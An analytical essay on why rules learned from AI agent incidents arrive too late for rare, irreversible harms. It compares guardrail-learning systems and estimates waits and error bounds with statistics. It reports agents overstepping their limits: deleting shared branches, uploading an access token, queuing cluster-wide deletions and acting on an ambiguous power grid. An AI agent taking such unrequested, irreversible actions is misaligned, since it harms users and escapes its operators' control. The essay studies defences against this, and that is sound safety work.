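# Why learning safety rules from incidents fails for rare, irreversible harms by AI agents

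## What does it mean to learn safety rules from incidents?

Learning safety rules from incidents means waiting until something goes wrong, finding out why, and writing a rule to prevent it from going wrong the same way again. Software engineers have long done this, and some now do it for AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of a safety feature in its coding agent, describes a typical case. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a body of code, and it may be stored on the programmer's own machine or on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the local ones. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such misbehaviour, and it now ships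 the agent with more than twenty block rules that should stop a command like this one.

Typically, an agent deletes something it should have left alone. Someone then writes a postmortem, which analyzes the incident and its causes and recommends changes. One of those changes is a new rule that stops the next attempt at that kind of deletion. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter on how the company runs its large computer systems, describes the main purpose of a postmortem as making the same failure less likely, or less damaging if it recurs. The chapter warns that without a formal process like this, incidents may repeat indefinitely.

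Incident-driven rule induction means deriving general prohibitions from records of past failures, whether people or programs do the deriving. In *My AI Adoption Journey*, the programmer Hashimoto (2026) describes a habit of engineering a fix every time an agent makes a mistake. Each line in the agents' instruction file for one of his projects is based on a particular bad behaviour, and he reports that the file has almost completely stopped those behaviours. In *AIR* (2026), a program wrote new rules after each round of incidents, and the count for an agent controlling a body fell from 67 incidents to 5 and then to 2. The later rounds used tasks that resembled the earlier ones, so the result applies to failures that recur.

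A safety rule learned from an incident comes too late to prevent that incident. This is easy to overlook when an agent deletes a few branches, because the loss can be repaired and the rule can prevent the same failure from recurring often. When a failure is rare and irreversible, the first incident may account for most of the harm the safety system was meant to prevent.

### Agents, tool calls and guardrails

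There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines one practically, as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling outside services or sending messages to other agents. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), puts more weight on autonomy and defines agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some independence, using tools as needed to reach specific goals. Either definition works here, because in both, tools are how an agent changes anything outside itself.

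A tool may be a web browser, a programming environment or access to a bank account. To use one, the language model at the core of the agent writes a structured request, such as one to run a command. The program around the model carries out the request and returns the result. A single task may take hundreds of these requests, known as tool calls, and most only read a file or run a test.

A guardrail is a component that checks an agent's requested action before it is carried out, and either allows or blocks it. It can err by letting a harmful action through or by blocking a harmless one, which is called a false block. A rule learned from an incident usually ends up in the guardrail or in the written instructions that the agent reads before it starts.

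### What counts as an incident

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines agent incidents as events involving the use of an AI agent that directly or indirectly cause harm. It also cites the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which lists the harms that qualify: injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD separately defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

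Other bodies define incidents differently. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) reports that the OECD found regulations and databases disagree on whether an incident requires actual harm and whether near misses count. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also includes alleged harms. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of luck or a working safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one in which an agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of processors. The guardrail flagged the commands before they ran. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) calls near misses a valuable source of learning.

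From here on, "incident" means an event in which an agent or software system caused actual harm or disruption. If near misses counted, a system could learn from an incident without any harm or disruption having occurred, and an argument about the consequences of the first harm would depend on how "incident" was defined.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

The complaint that rules learned from incidents come too late can mean at least three things. Each requires different evidence, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

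The delay claim is that a system that waits for a failure to recur acts too late. The recurrence threshold is the number of supporting incidents a rule needs before the system applies it. With a threshold of five, four more people suffer the harm after it is first recorded. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that waits in this way, holding back a broad new rule until enough reports support it.

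Some systems wait for several reports before applying a rule because users misattribute failures, disagree with each other, and report preferences as if they were safety problems. A rule with one report behind it and none against it has a perfect record but almost no evidence. If the system applied every such rule immediately, some would rest on misunderstandings and cause false blocks. The delay is still a design choice, and a designer can remove it by lowering the threshold to one, perhaps only for reports of serious harm. Hashimoto's habit amounts to a threshold of one, as does Google's list of common triggers for a postmortem, which includes data loss of any kind. The delay claim is therefore correct about systems with a high threshold, but lowering the threshold would cause more false blocks.

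The first-loss claim is that any system that learns only from actual incidents must suffer the first one. This follows from the description of the system, so no experiment could refute it. Even if the threshold for adopting a rule is a single incident, that one harm still occurs. If the threshold is zero, the rule no longer comes from an incident and is instead a precautionary rule, a restriction adopted because a harm is possible, before it has occurred.

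This claim is true by definition, but it has two limits. First, it covers only companies that learn solely from their own incidents. A company can also learn from near misses, other companies' incidents, or failures that testers provoke on purpose. *AgentGuard* (2026), for example, builds guardrails from documented failures of coding agents on tasks that testers had seeded with a step meant to elicit bad behaviour. Second, "the first one" means the first incident of its kind, and how wide a kind is depends on how general the rules are. If the lost branches lead to a rule against deleting any shared data on a vague request, rather than just branches that match a certain pattern, the rule also protects databases, even if nobody has lost one yet.

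The coverage claim is that rules learned from frequent small failures do not cover rare large ones, so it depends on how common such lucky extensions are. There are plausible arguments on both sides. Small and large failures may have the same causes. Anthropic explains the deleted branches, the upload of an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and an attempted change to a live database in the same way: the model was so eager to help that it took steps the user had not intended. If overeager agents also cause the worst losses, a broad rule against unrequested steps might prevent some of them. On the other hand, a very large loss may require several safeguards to fail together, which small failures seldom reveal. Or it may come from an action that is harmless nearly everywhere. A command that restarts a service can run a million times without harm and then take down the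 one service a hospital network depends on. No earlier incident would have suggested a rule against it. Only records of real failures can show which pattern is more common, and the answer may differ between kinds of action, such as file deletion and financial transfers.

The argument about rare harms depends on the first-loss claim and the coverage claim together. A system that learns only from incidents is bound to suffer a first catastrophe only if no rule learned from a smaller failure would have prevented it. If the coverage claim turned out to be mostly false, the first-loss claim would still be true but would matter much less. The delay claim is the easiest of the three to notice in a given product, but it matters least to this argument.

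### An invented fleet

Suppose a company runs agents that together make 10 million tool calls a day, and a call can go wrong in three ways.

| Harm | What happens | Base rate per tool call | Loss each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | An agent overwrites a file | 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | $10 |
| B | An agent destroys one customer's database together with its backups | 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) | $1 million |
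| C | An agent damages a system on which many people and firms depend | 1 in 100 billion (10⁻¹¹) | $100 billion |

The base rate is how often a kind of harm occurs per action. All the figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Losses this unequal suggest a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few extreme events make up much of the total.

The table assumes that the rates stay constant and that one call does not affect the next. Real harms often don't fit these assumptions. Destroying a database and its backups, for instance, may take several calls that are each unremarkable, and the example then attributes the harm to the call that completes it. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy has a related limit, because for most of its customers the company could examine tool calls only one at a time and could not see how they combined into longer sequences.

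Unlike the reader, who can look up the rate of C, the company has only its record of what has happened so far. Until C first occurs, that record is the same whether the true rate is one in 100 billion or zero.

### Rare for whom, irreversible for whom

"Rare" may mean rare per action or rare across the whole fleet, and a harm can be the first without being the second. Take a fourth harm, outside the table, that occurs once in a million calls. A single developer whose agent makes 200 calls a day would wait nearly fourteen years for it on average and could reasonably ignore it. The fleet as a whole would see it about ten times a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gap between testing and use, noting that developers typically evaluate a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. Behaviour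 that never appeared in a test can therefore be routine in deployment. For incident-driven rule induction, rarity across the fleet, or across all the fleets that share records, is what matters, because it determines how soon there is an incident to learn from.

An irreversible action need not do irreversible harm, which is harm that no later action can undo or adequately compensate for within the time that matters. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by Anthropic's customers, about 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. The figure is rough because Anthropic's own model classified the calls and some may have been simulations. The company's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. If the email contains a mistake, the sender can't unsend it but can usually send a correction, and little is lost.

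By that definition, irreversibility is a matter of degree and depends on circumstances as much as on the command. Anthropic describes the deletion of the remote branches as irreversible, but a colleague who still has a copy of a deleted branch can restore it in a minute. If the only copy was on the server, weeks of work may be lost. For its review of real sessions, Anthropic graded harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file, which is fully reversible and affects only the user's own workspace, scores 0. Deleting rows from a company's live database scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company, such as a leak of all its source code, scores 10. Combining severity and permanence in one score is convenient for grading, but it can obscure the difference between a severe harm that can be undone and a minor one that can't.

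Harm A belongs near the bottom of such a scale because someone can restore the file or write it again, and $10 covers the time. Harm C lies beyond the top because it falls on many organisations at once and nobody could pay for it. It is a one-shot harm, meaning an irreversible harm so large that its first occurrence defeats the purpose of the safety system. Harm B is harder to place because its severity depends on who bears it. The company that runs the fleet can perhaps pay the million dollars, add a rule and keep its other customers. The customer who lost the database may be out of business before the money arrives, and for that customer B was a one-shot harm too.

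## How do current systems turn agent failures into rules?

The simplest way to turn a failure into a rule is to add a line to the agent's instruction file. A training course from Anthropic includes a sample file with a list titled "Things Claude gets wrong". The list has a rule against logging the contents of requests to a certain service, because they may include personal data, and a rule against changing the versions of outside software packages, because a different team manages them.

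Advice differs on when to add a line. Hashimoto does it after every mistake, while Anthropic's documentation suggests doing it when the agent makes the same mistake a second time. OpenAI similarly advises users of its coding agent, Codex, to ask the agent for a retrospective and update the file after the same mistake happens twice. OpenAI favors restraint because it considers a short, accurate file more useful than a long one full of vague rules.

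In practice the threshold is loose. Anthropic also recommends adding a line when a code review catches something the agent should have known, and a review usually happens before the code can do any damage. A developer whose agent has destroyed a database will probably add a rule after the first incident.

The method seems to work very well for frequent mistakes. Vaughan (2026) describes a paper by Aggarwal and Ghalaty in which an instruction file accumulated rules from every code review on a platform of more than 35 services. During four weeks of observation, no kind of error covered by a rule recurred. That is a strong result for errors that used to occur every few days, but an error that occurs once in ten years probably wouldn't appear in four weeks even without a rule.

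Writing rules by hand also requires someone to study each failure. A company whose agents make ten million tool calls a day may receive more complaints than its developers can read, and some will be wrong. Researchers have therefore tried to automate turning failures into rules.

### LiSA: counting reports before trusting a rule

Kim and colleagues built LiSA around a base guardrail, a fixed language model that reads a proposed action and outputs "allow" or "refuse". The guardrail can consult a store of written policies, which changes over time. When it gets a case wrong, a user may report the mistake and the correct answer. At the end of each day, a stronger model reads the day's reports and writes up to three policies that generalise from them, and the program merges policies that are nearly the same.

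These policies can permit as well as forbid. One that emerged from the experiments allows people in confidential roles to share public information such as event schedules. It corrects false blocks, and by the end it had 170 supporting reports and 2 contradicting ones.

LiSA counts the reports that support each broad policy (*s*) and the reports that contradict it (*c*). When the guardrail later uses the policy, user feedback that agrees with it adds one to *s*, and feedback that disagrees adds one to *c*. LiSA uses these counts to estimate how often the policy would be right in future cases. Before any reports, it treats every accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Its estimate then becomes the probability distribution Beta(1+*s*, 1+*c*), which moves towards the observed success rate and narrows as evidence accumulates.

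The program then takes the lower 5% quantile of this distribution and passes the policy to the guardrail only if that value is at least 0.55. This means there is at least a 95% probability that the policy's accuracy is 55% or higher.

If there are no contradicting reports, the probability that the accuracy lies below some value *x* is *x*^(1+*s*). Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *x* gives the 5% quantile, 0.05^(1/(1+*s*)).

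| Supporting reports, none contradicting | Lower 5% quantile | Does the guardrail see the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.224 | No |
| 2 | 0.368 | No |
| 3 | 0.473 | No |
| 4 | 0.549 | No |
| 5 | 0.607 | Yes |

Four reports fall short by less than a thousandth. A policy needs about seven supporting reports if one report contradicts it, and about fifteen if five do.

The gate exists to keep out policies whose perfect record rests on only a few reports. To see how much harm such policies do, Kim and colleagues flipped the labels on 20% of the reports at random, so that some users in effect complained about correct decisions. They measured the results with F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of blocked actions that really were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful actions that the guardrail blocked. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it comes near 1 only if both are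 high. (Kim and colleagues compute it for refusals and for approvals, and average them.)

The gate, which makes LiSA wait for more evidence, mainly protects against bad reports. With a fifth of the labels wrong, LiSA scored 0.917 with the full gate, 0.883 with a gate that used only the success rate and not the number of reports, and 0.854 with no gate. With all the labels right, the gate made little difference to the score (0.962 with it and 0.959 without it), although results varied less between runs when it was in place.

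LiSA as a whole also performs much better than the guardrail it starts from. With accurate labels, the fixed guardrail scored 0.818, while LiSA reached 0.962 by the last day. Each simulation ran for five or ten days, with 50 or 60 cases a day, and the scores come from cases LiSA never learned from. The test was easier than real use in one respect: every wrong decision was reported, whereas real users report only some mistakes. Kim and colleagues also point out that errors in real reports may be systematic, while the simulated ones were random.

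Suppose an agent destroys a customer's database, the customer reports it, and no other report comes in that day. LiSA writes a policy against such deletions and gives it a confidence of 0.224. The next day another agent proposes the same kind of deletion, and the base guardrail, which allowed the first one, evaluates the second without being given the policy. LiSA also stores similar past cases, but it provides them to the guardrail only when it also provides at least one rule. The wait for the other four reports depends on how often the harm occurs.

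Severity doesn't affect *s*, which rises by one whether the agent is reported for losing a database or for sharing a colleague's birthday. LiSA does allow separate thresholds for policies that refuse and policies that permit, and lowering the refusal threshold to 0.22 would let a refusal policy take effect after a single uncontradicted report. But the lower threshold would apply to every refusal policy, so one based on the birthday report would pass as easily as one based on the database report. Kim and colleagues recommend setting the thresholds according to the relative harm of the two kinds of error, but acknowledge that they haven't shown this works. In their simulations, most of the surviving policies soon had high confidence anyway, so changing the thresholds revealed little.

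LiSA's base guardrail stays on throughout, so the system does not have to wait for five disasters before it can block a harmful action. If the base guardrail already refuses to delete databases, it does so even when no deletion has been reported. Any other unreported harm also gets whatever protection the base guardrail provides.

Some of LiSA's rules bypass the gate and don't have to wait. When similar cases have opposite right answers, even if there are only two, LiSA writes narrow local rules to mark the boundary between them. For example, if one customer reports the loss of a database and another complains that the guardrail refused to delete a similar one that was disposable, LiSA can write local rules that night. These rules also contributed more to the score than the gate did. With accurate labels, removing them lowered LiSA's F1 from 0.962 to 0.931. For a rare harm, though, there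 may be no such pair of cases.

In LiSA, five supporting reports also need not come from five similar incidents. LiSA groups all the reports from one day into a single batch, and a new policy starts with one supporting report for every report in the batch whose right answer matches the policy's, whatever that report was about. If four other users report unrelated privacy leaks on the day the database disappears, the policy against deleting databases starts with five supporting reports and passes the gate that night. If one more user complains of a false block, that counts as a contradiction and keeps the policy out. The delay for a rare harm therefore depends partly on what else users reported that day, so the count is hard to defend as a measure of evidence about databases.

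Two of the three benchmarks cover whether it is appropriate to share a piece of information, and the third covers requests for harmful behaviour. Whether a colleague may hear about a client's insurance, for example, depends on local custom. The question comes up often and a wrong answer rarely causes serious harm, so counting reports is a reasonable way to learn such customs. The benchmarks don't test how well counting reports would work for harms such as deleted databases.

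### AutoSpec: editing rules that experts wrote

*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from rules written by experts and uses labelled examples to repair them. The rules consist of predicates, which are yes-or-no tests on a single action. One predicate might test whether a command deletes files, and another whether it affects only temporary files. An expert can combine the two into a rule that blocks any command that deletes files unless it affects only temporary ones. The experiments used 16 to 24 predicates for each kind of agent.

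The examples are traces, which are records of what an agent did in a session, each labeled "safe" or "unsafe". AutoSpec counts a whole trace as blocked if a rule matches any action in it. The rules can therefore be wrong by failing to block an unsafe trace or by blocking a safe one.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the repair with a rule that blocks any script that makes a network call. In the first round, the program finds nine harmless scripts that the rule blocks because they fetch software packages. To exempt them, it adds an exception based on a predicate that detects package managers. In the second round, it finds one harmful script that got through. This script reads login credentials and sends them to an outside machine by a route that the network predicate doesn't detect. Two other predicates, one for reading credentials and one for contacting an outside machine, both hold for this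 script but not for the wrongly blocked ones, so the program adds a second rule that combines them.

The program finds these predicates with inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples. It supplies the unsafe traces that the rules missed and the safe traces that they blocked, then looks for the simplest combination of predicates that covers the unsafe traces and none of the safe ones. It turns the result into possible edits, which can add a condition to a rule, add an exception, drop a condition or create a new rule. The program scores each edited set of rules on all the labelled traces and keeps the best one if it improves on the current set. It stops when no edit helps, when the score reaches a target or when it reaches the limit on rounds.

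In this example, one missed script was enough to produce a new rule. AutoSpec has no recurrence threshold like LiSA's, so the delay claim doesn't apply to it directly.

Ma and colleagues tested it on 291 traces, 191 from agents that run code and 100 from simulated household robots. For code, the expert rules caused 31 false blocks and missed one unsafe trace. The repaired rules caused two false blocks and missed none, raising F1 from 0.698 to 0.980. For robots, the expert rules caused no false blocks but missed 35 unsafe traces. The repaired rules caused four false blocks and missed three unsafe traces, raising F1 from 0.493 to 0.933.

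The robot result may overstate how well the method works. Ma and colleagues describe the test traces as separate from those used for repair, but the counts add up to 52 unsafe traces, which is every unsafe robot trace in the collection, so the test may have included traces used for repair. A separate experiment learned rules from 70% of the tasks and tested them on the other 30%. Its F1 scores were 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots, which are still large improvements on the expert rules.

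### What F1 does to one grave case

AutoSpec chooses between sets of rules by F1 first. Only if two sets tie does it compare precision, then the number of errors left, then the number of rules. F1 can be written in terms of three counts:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false blocks + misses)

A false block and a miss have the same weight in this formula. Suppose there are 100 unsafe traces, and the program has to choose between these sets of rules:

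| Set of rules | Unsafe traces caught | Misses | False blocks | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99 | 1 | 0 | 198/199 = 0.995 |
| Second | 100 | 0 | 3 | 200/203 = 0.985 |

The program keeps the first set, which misses one unsafe trace. It would still do so if the second set caused only two false blocks, which would score 0.990. With only one false block, the second set would score higher than the first, but only in the fifth decimal place. Under this scoring, catching the last unsafe trace therefore justifies at most one false block.

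This trade-off is sensible if the missed trace is an overwritten file that costs $10 to restore. But the missed trace could also be harm B from the invented fleet, the destruction of a customer's database and its backups, which costs $1 million. If each false block wastes $10 of somebody's time, the first set of rules then costs $1 million and the second costs $30, yet their F1 scores don't change.

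The target score, an F1 of 0.95 for the code agents, creates a similar problem. With 100 unsafe traces, a set of rules that misses nine of them and blocks no safe ones scores 0.953. The program then stops without trying to repair any of the nine, even if they are the most harmful failures in the collection.

A designer could fix this fairly easily by changing how the loop scores rules. For example, the score could weight each trace by the loss it represents, or any set of rules that misses a trace marked as grave could fail automatically. Someone would have to supply the weights, but even a rough guess would be better than treating a lost database and a lost scratch file as equal.

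AutoSpec has a harder problem with harms that are absent from the traces. Suppose an expert has written a rule against something that has never happened. The labelled traces then contain no unsafe session for the rule to catch, but they may contain harmless ones that it blocks. An exception that lets those harmless sessions through raises F1, even if it would also allow the harm the rule was meant to prevent. AutoSpec can therefore weaken a precautionary rule because the harm hasn't occurred yet. For the code agents, most of the improvement came from removing false blocks. This helps users, but the test can't show whether one of the new exceptions also lets through something rarer than the failures in the collection.

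AutoSpec does have two advantages over a system that learns only from incidents. It starts with expert knowledge, so it offers some protection from the first day. It can also learn from actions that never took place. Ma and colleagues intend for an agent to ask the user's permission before a doubtful tool call, and the user's answer becomes the label. If a user refuses to let an agent delete a live database, the system gains an unsafe example without the database being lost. The first-loss claim therefore doesn't apply to failures caught this way.

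Learning from users' answers depends on the agent asking and the user noticing the danger. It also depends on the predicates, because if none of them distinguishes a database with a separate backup from one without, no rule built from them can treat the two differently. Ma and colleagues suggest using the errors that remain after the last round to identify missing predicates. The experiments didn't test how well users' answers would serve as labels, since the unsafe code traces came from an existing benchmark and researchers labelled all the traces by hand.

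### Other triggers for a new rule

Other systems use different kinds of evidence. *SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) learns from failures in test runs. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback that arrives after each task. *AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) doesn't require a failure, because the guardrail writes its checks when the agent proposes an action.

| System | What triggers a rule | Form of the rule | Does severity count? |
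|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | A mistake, often a repeated one | A line of plain text | If the developer thinks it should |
| LiSA | Users' reports, with a gate for broad policies | A written policy for the guardrail | No |
| AutoSpec | A labelled trace that the rules get wrong | A logical condition that a program can check | No |
| SHE | A failure in a test run | An edit to instructions, rules, memory or tool permissions | No, though the diagnosis records the type of harm |
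| SafeCoEvo | Feedback on a finished task | A written lesson, policy or procedure, plus retraining of a guard model | A miss costs more than a false block, but all misses cost the same |
| AGrail | A proposed action | A written check, sometimes with a tool to carry it out | No |

In each round of SHE, an agent attempts 15 tasks under normal conditions and under five kinds of attack, twice each, for a total of 180 runs. A model then diagnoses the failures and proposes edits. In one case, a user asked for the best note-taking app on their phone, and the agent searched for apps and tried to install one. A general restriction stopped the installation, and SHE then learned a narrower rule that lets the agent recommend apps but leaves installation to the user. After twenty rounds, the attack success rate had fallen from 8.6% to 5.5%, and the agent completed more of its tasks under attack.

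SHE keeps an edit only if the overall safety score rises and the usefulness score doesn't fall. This guards against rules that make an agent safe by making it useless, but it also rejects an edit that would protect against a catastrophe if that edit lowers the usefulness score even slightly. A failure that doesn't appear in the test runs never leads to an edit.

SafeCoEvo uses a more flexible recurrence threshold than LiSA, requiring more evidence for broader changes. One verified failure is enough to add a short lesson to the agent's memory. A new multi-step procedure requires the same failure in at least three separate tasks, and a single error by the guard model isn't enough to change how the system interprets that model's verdicts. This seems better than a single threshold, because a narrow lesson that turns out to be wrong does limited damage.

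In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a user reported power cuts in the northern part of a city. The agent noted that it couldn't tell which of the listed grids was the northern one, but it still sent a maintenance order to one of them and tried to restore its power. From this one failure, SafeCoEvo wrote a lesson against changing critical infrastructure while the target is ambiguous. The lesson doesn't mention power cuts or that particular grid, so it would also apply to a water system. A lesson this broad, drawn from a small failure, might prevent a similar but larger one.

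The results suggest that such lessons don't always carry over to new tasks. Over a stream of 1,024 tasks, 14.0% ended in an unsafe outcome with SafeCoEvo and 24.1% with a version of SHE that learned from the same stream. Cheng and colleagues then froze the system and tested it on new tasks. On those that involved deliberate attacks, the rate of unsafe outcomes fell from 20% with the original safety system to zero after learning. On 100 ordinary safety tasks, it rose from 17% to 23%, and returned to 17% only when the guard model had trained on the whole stream. The six-point rise is small and could be chance. Still, the lessons helped a great deal against attacks, which tend to follow a pattern, and brought no measurable benefit on the ordinary tasks. The coverage claim would predict this, although these tests can't separate rare harms from common ones.

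AGrail comes closest to a precautionary system. A model uses general criteria about the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information to write checks for each proposed action. If an agent is about to move a file, AGrail can check whether the destination already holds a file of the same name, and so prevent an accidental overwrite even if none has happened before. In tests with an agent that operated a computer, it stopped every attempt to hijack the agent with hidden instructions and blocked 4.4% of harmless actions. It did less well when Kim and colleagues adapted it to their three benchmarks, two of which concern privacy. Its average F1 was 0.857, against LiSA's 0.962, probably because general criteria are a poor guide to local customs.

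AGrail stores and reuses its checks, and a second model revises them as similar actions come up. The second model deletes checks that are redundant or incorrect, or that block legitimate actions. This should improve the checks for common actions. But a check against a very rare harm may block many legitimate actions before it stops a harmful one, and the second model may delete it before then.

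## How many incidents does a rule need, and how long do they take to arrive?

The frequency of a harm determines both how long a system that learns from incidents takes to get its rule and how long a check sits unused before it stops a harmful action. The standard calculation of the wait treats incidents as a Poisson process, meaning that they occur independently at a constant average rate, λ (lambda), which is the number of tool calls per day times the base rate. For harm B in the invented fleet, ten million calls a day at a rate of one in 100 million give 0.1 incidents a day.

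In a Poisson process with rate λ, the probability of no incident in a period *t* is e^(−λ*t*), and the average gap between incidents is 1/λ. The *k*-th incident comes after *k* such gaps, so the expected wait for it is *k*/λ. If a rule needs *k* incidents and works perfectly from then on, the fleet still suffers *k* losses first, and a lower rate only delays them.

With *k* = 5, the number of uncontradicted reports that LiSA's gate requires, the fleet's three harms look like this:

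| Harm | Incidents per day | Expected wait for the first | Expected wait for the fifth | Losses before the rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1.4 minutes | 7 minutes | $50 |
| B | 0.1 | 10 days | 50 days | $5 million |
| C | 0.0001 | 27 years | 137 years | $500 billion |

Evidence about harm A arrives so quickly that other delays matter more. If a system updated its rules every night, agents would overwrite about a thousand files, at a cost of $10,000, before a new rule took effect. The rule would then save $10,000 a day, so that cost is still modest.

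The 27 years for harm C is an average, so C could occur sooner. The chance that it occurs in the first year is about 3.6%, and the chance that it occurs within 19 years is 50%. A Poisson process is memoryless, so after 20 years without C, the expected wait is still another 27 years.

These figures also assume that somebody reports every incident. If only one customer in four reports a lost database, then on average the fifth report arrives after 200 days, when the agents have already destroyed 20 databases. People would almost certainly notice Harm C, so underreporting mostly affects medium-sized harms.

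### What a lower threshold gains and costs

Lowering *k* from five to one prevents four losses for each kind of harm. For B, the rule is in place 40 days sooner, which saves $4 million. For C, the change would prevent the second to fifth catastrophes, but these are so far in the future that preventing them matters little to anyone running the fleet today.

A lower threshold produces more spurious rules. Suppose the agents perform 1,000 kinds of harmless action, and each kind attracts a mistaken complaint once in 100 days on average. Within 90 days, the system would wrongly forbid about 593 of the 1,000 kinds with a threshold of one complaint, but only about two with a threshold of five. Requiring several complaints filters out random mistakes very effectively because the same kind of action rarely attracts five of them in that time.

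Some mistaken reports lead to rules that permit an action, and these rules can be worse than false blocks. Kim and colleagues note that a single poorly supported policy may cause a privacy leak if it leads the guardrail to allow something it should have refused. This is a reason to use LiSA's separate thresholds and lower only the one for prohibitions.

The filter has a serious drawback for rare harms because it relies on the number of reports. In this example, each harmless kind of action draws a complaint once every 100 days, while C occurs once every 10,000 days, so each harmless kind looks a hundred times more dangerous than C.

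Instead of waiting for more reports, a company can investigate the first one. If a database is reported destroyed, an engineer can check the logs and establish within hours whether an agent destroyed it. One confirmed report then justifies a rule, with little risk that the rule rests on a misunderstanding. A company can investigate every report if it loses one database every ten days, but not if agents overwrite a thousand files a day. Investigating each report seems to be the best way to use a threshold of one, though it doesn't prevent the first loss.

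### What a clean record proves

While the company waits for C, its record without such an incident grows longer. People naturally take this as a sign of safety, and they are partly right.

If the true rate of C is *p* per call, the probability that the fleet makes *n* independent calls without C is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This probability falls as *p* rises, and the rate at which it reaches 5% is the 95% upper bound. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*, a result called the rule of three.

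*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who claimed perfect records in keyhole surgery. It applied the rule to published series of operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bound for such an injury ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the series. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make a side effect look more common than it is.

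Suppose the company replaces its model every 90 days. In that time the fleet makes 900 million calls, and if C never occurs, the upper bound is 3.3 × 10⁻⁹, more than 300 times the true rate of 10⁻¹¹. A fleet that caused C once a month on average would still have a 5% chance of getting through the 90 days without it. The same model would have to run for 82 years without causing C to bring the bound down to the true rate.

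For harm B, at the rate in the table, the fleet should lose about nine databases in the same 90 days, and the chance of losing none is about 1 in 8,000. If it loses none, the company has good reason to believe that its agents are safer than the table assumes.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes this distinction for safety tests in which researchers try to provoke harmful output. Kaur asks how far a test result should shift the odds between a given rate of harm and half that rate. If the given rate is 1% and none of 520 test prompts produces harmful output, the result favours the lower rate by a factor of nearly 14. If the given rate is 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3, and a single harmful output would be stronger evidence for the higher rate. The same calculation for harm C over the fleet's 900 million calls gives a factor of 1.005. Kaur examined eight sets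 of tests and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that the number of labelled test runs needed to estimate a failure rate to a given relative precision grows in inverse proportion to that rate, and that developers still mostly run the tests and count the failures. This limits what regulators could require. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that regulators publicly fix an acceptable failure rate in advance and certify an AI system only if the upper bound on its failure rate is below that level. If the acceptable rate for C were 10⁻¹¹, no company that replaced its model every 90 days could pass by counting failures in a fleet of this size.

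One weakness of the rule of three is that it ignores everything except the count. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) illustrates this with a new contrast agent, a substance that makes organs visible on X-rays. None of the first 167 patients has a serious reaction, so the rule gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the rate of such reactions. But doctors know that the old agent causes them in 0.15% of patients, and they have reason to think the new one is similar. Including this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution that describes beliefs before the data arrive, lowers the bound to 0.11%.

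They also show that a cautious bound can mislead when used in a further calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three for the false-positive rate would have put her chance of having the disorder at about 2%, while the average rate implied by all the evidence gave about 5%. An engineer would face the same problem the first time a guardrail flagged an attempt at C, because an upper bound on the false-alarm rate would make the alarm look less credible than it should.

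Prior knowledge can therefore justify more confidence than the count alone. A company may have good grounds for thinking that C is very rare, for example because its agents can't reach the systems so many people depend on. But that confidence comes from what the company knows about access, and the 90 clean days have added almost nothing to it.

### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Designers of civil aircraft work to a limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

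An observer begins with no opinion about a program's failure rate and sees it run for a time *t*₀ without failing. The probability that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is then *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), which is one half when *t* equals *t*₀. After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000, but an even chance of a further billion would require a billion hours without failure first. An observer who is prepared to test for only a thousand hours, but wants to show that the program will probably run for a million, essentially has to believe this before testing begins.

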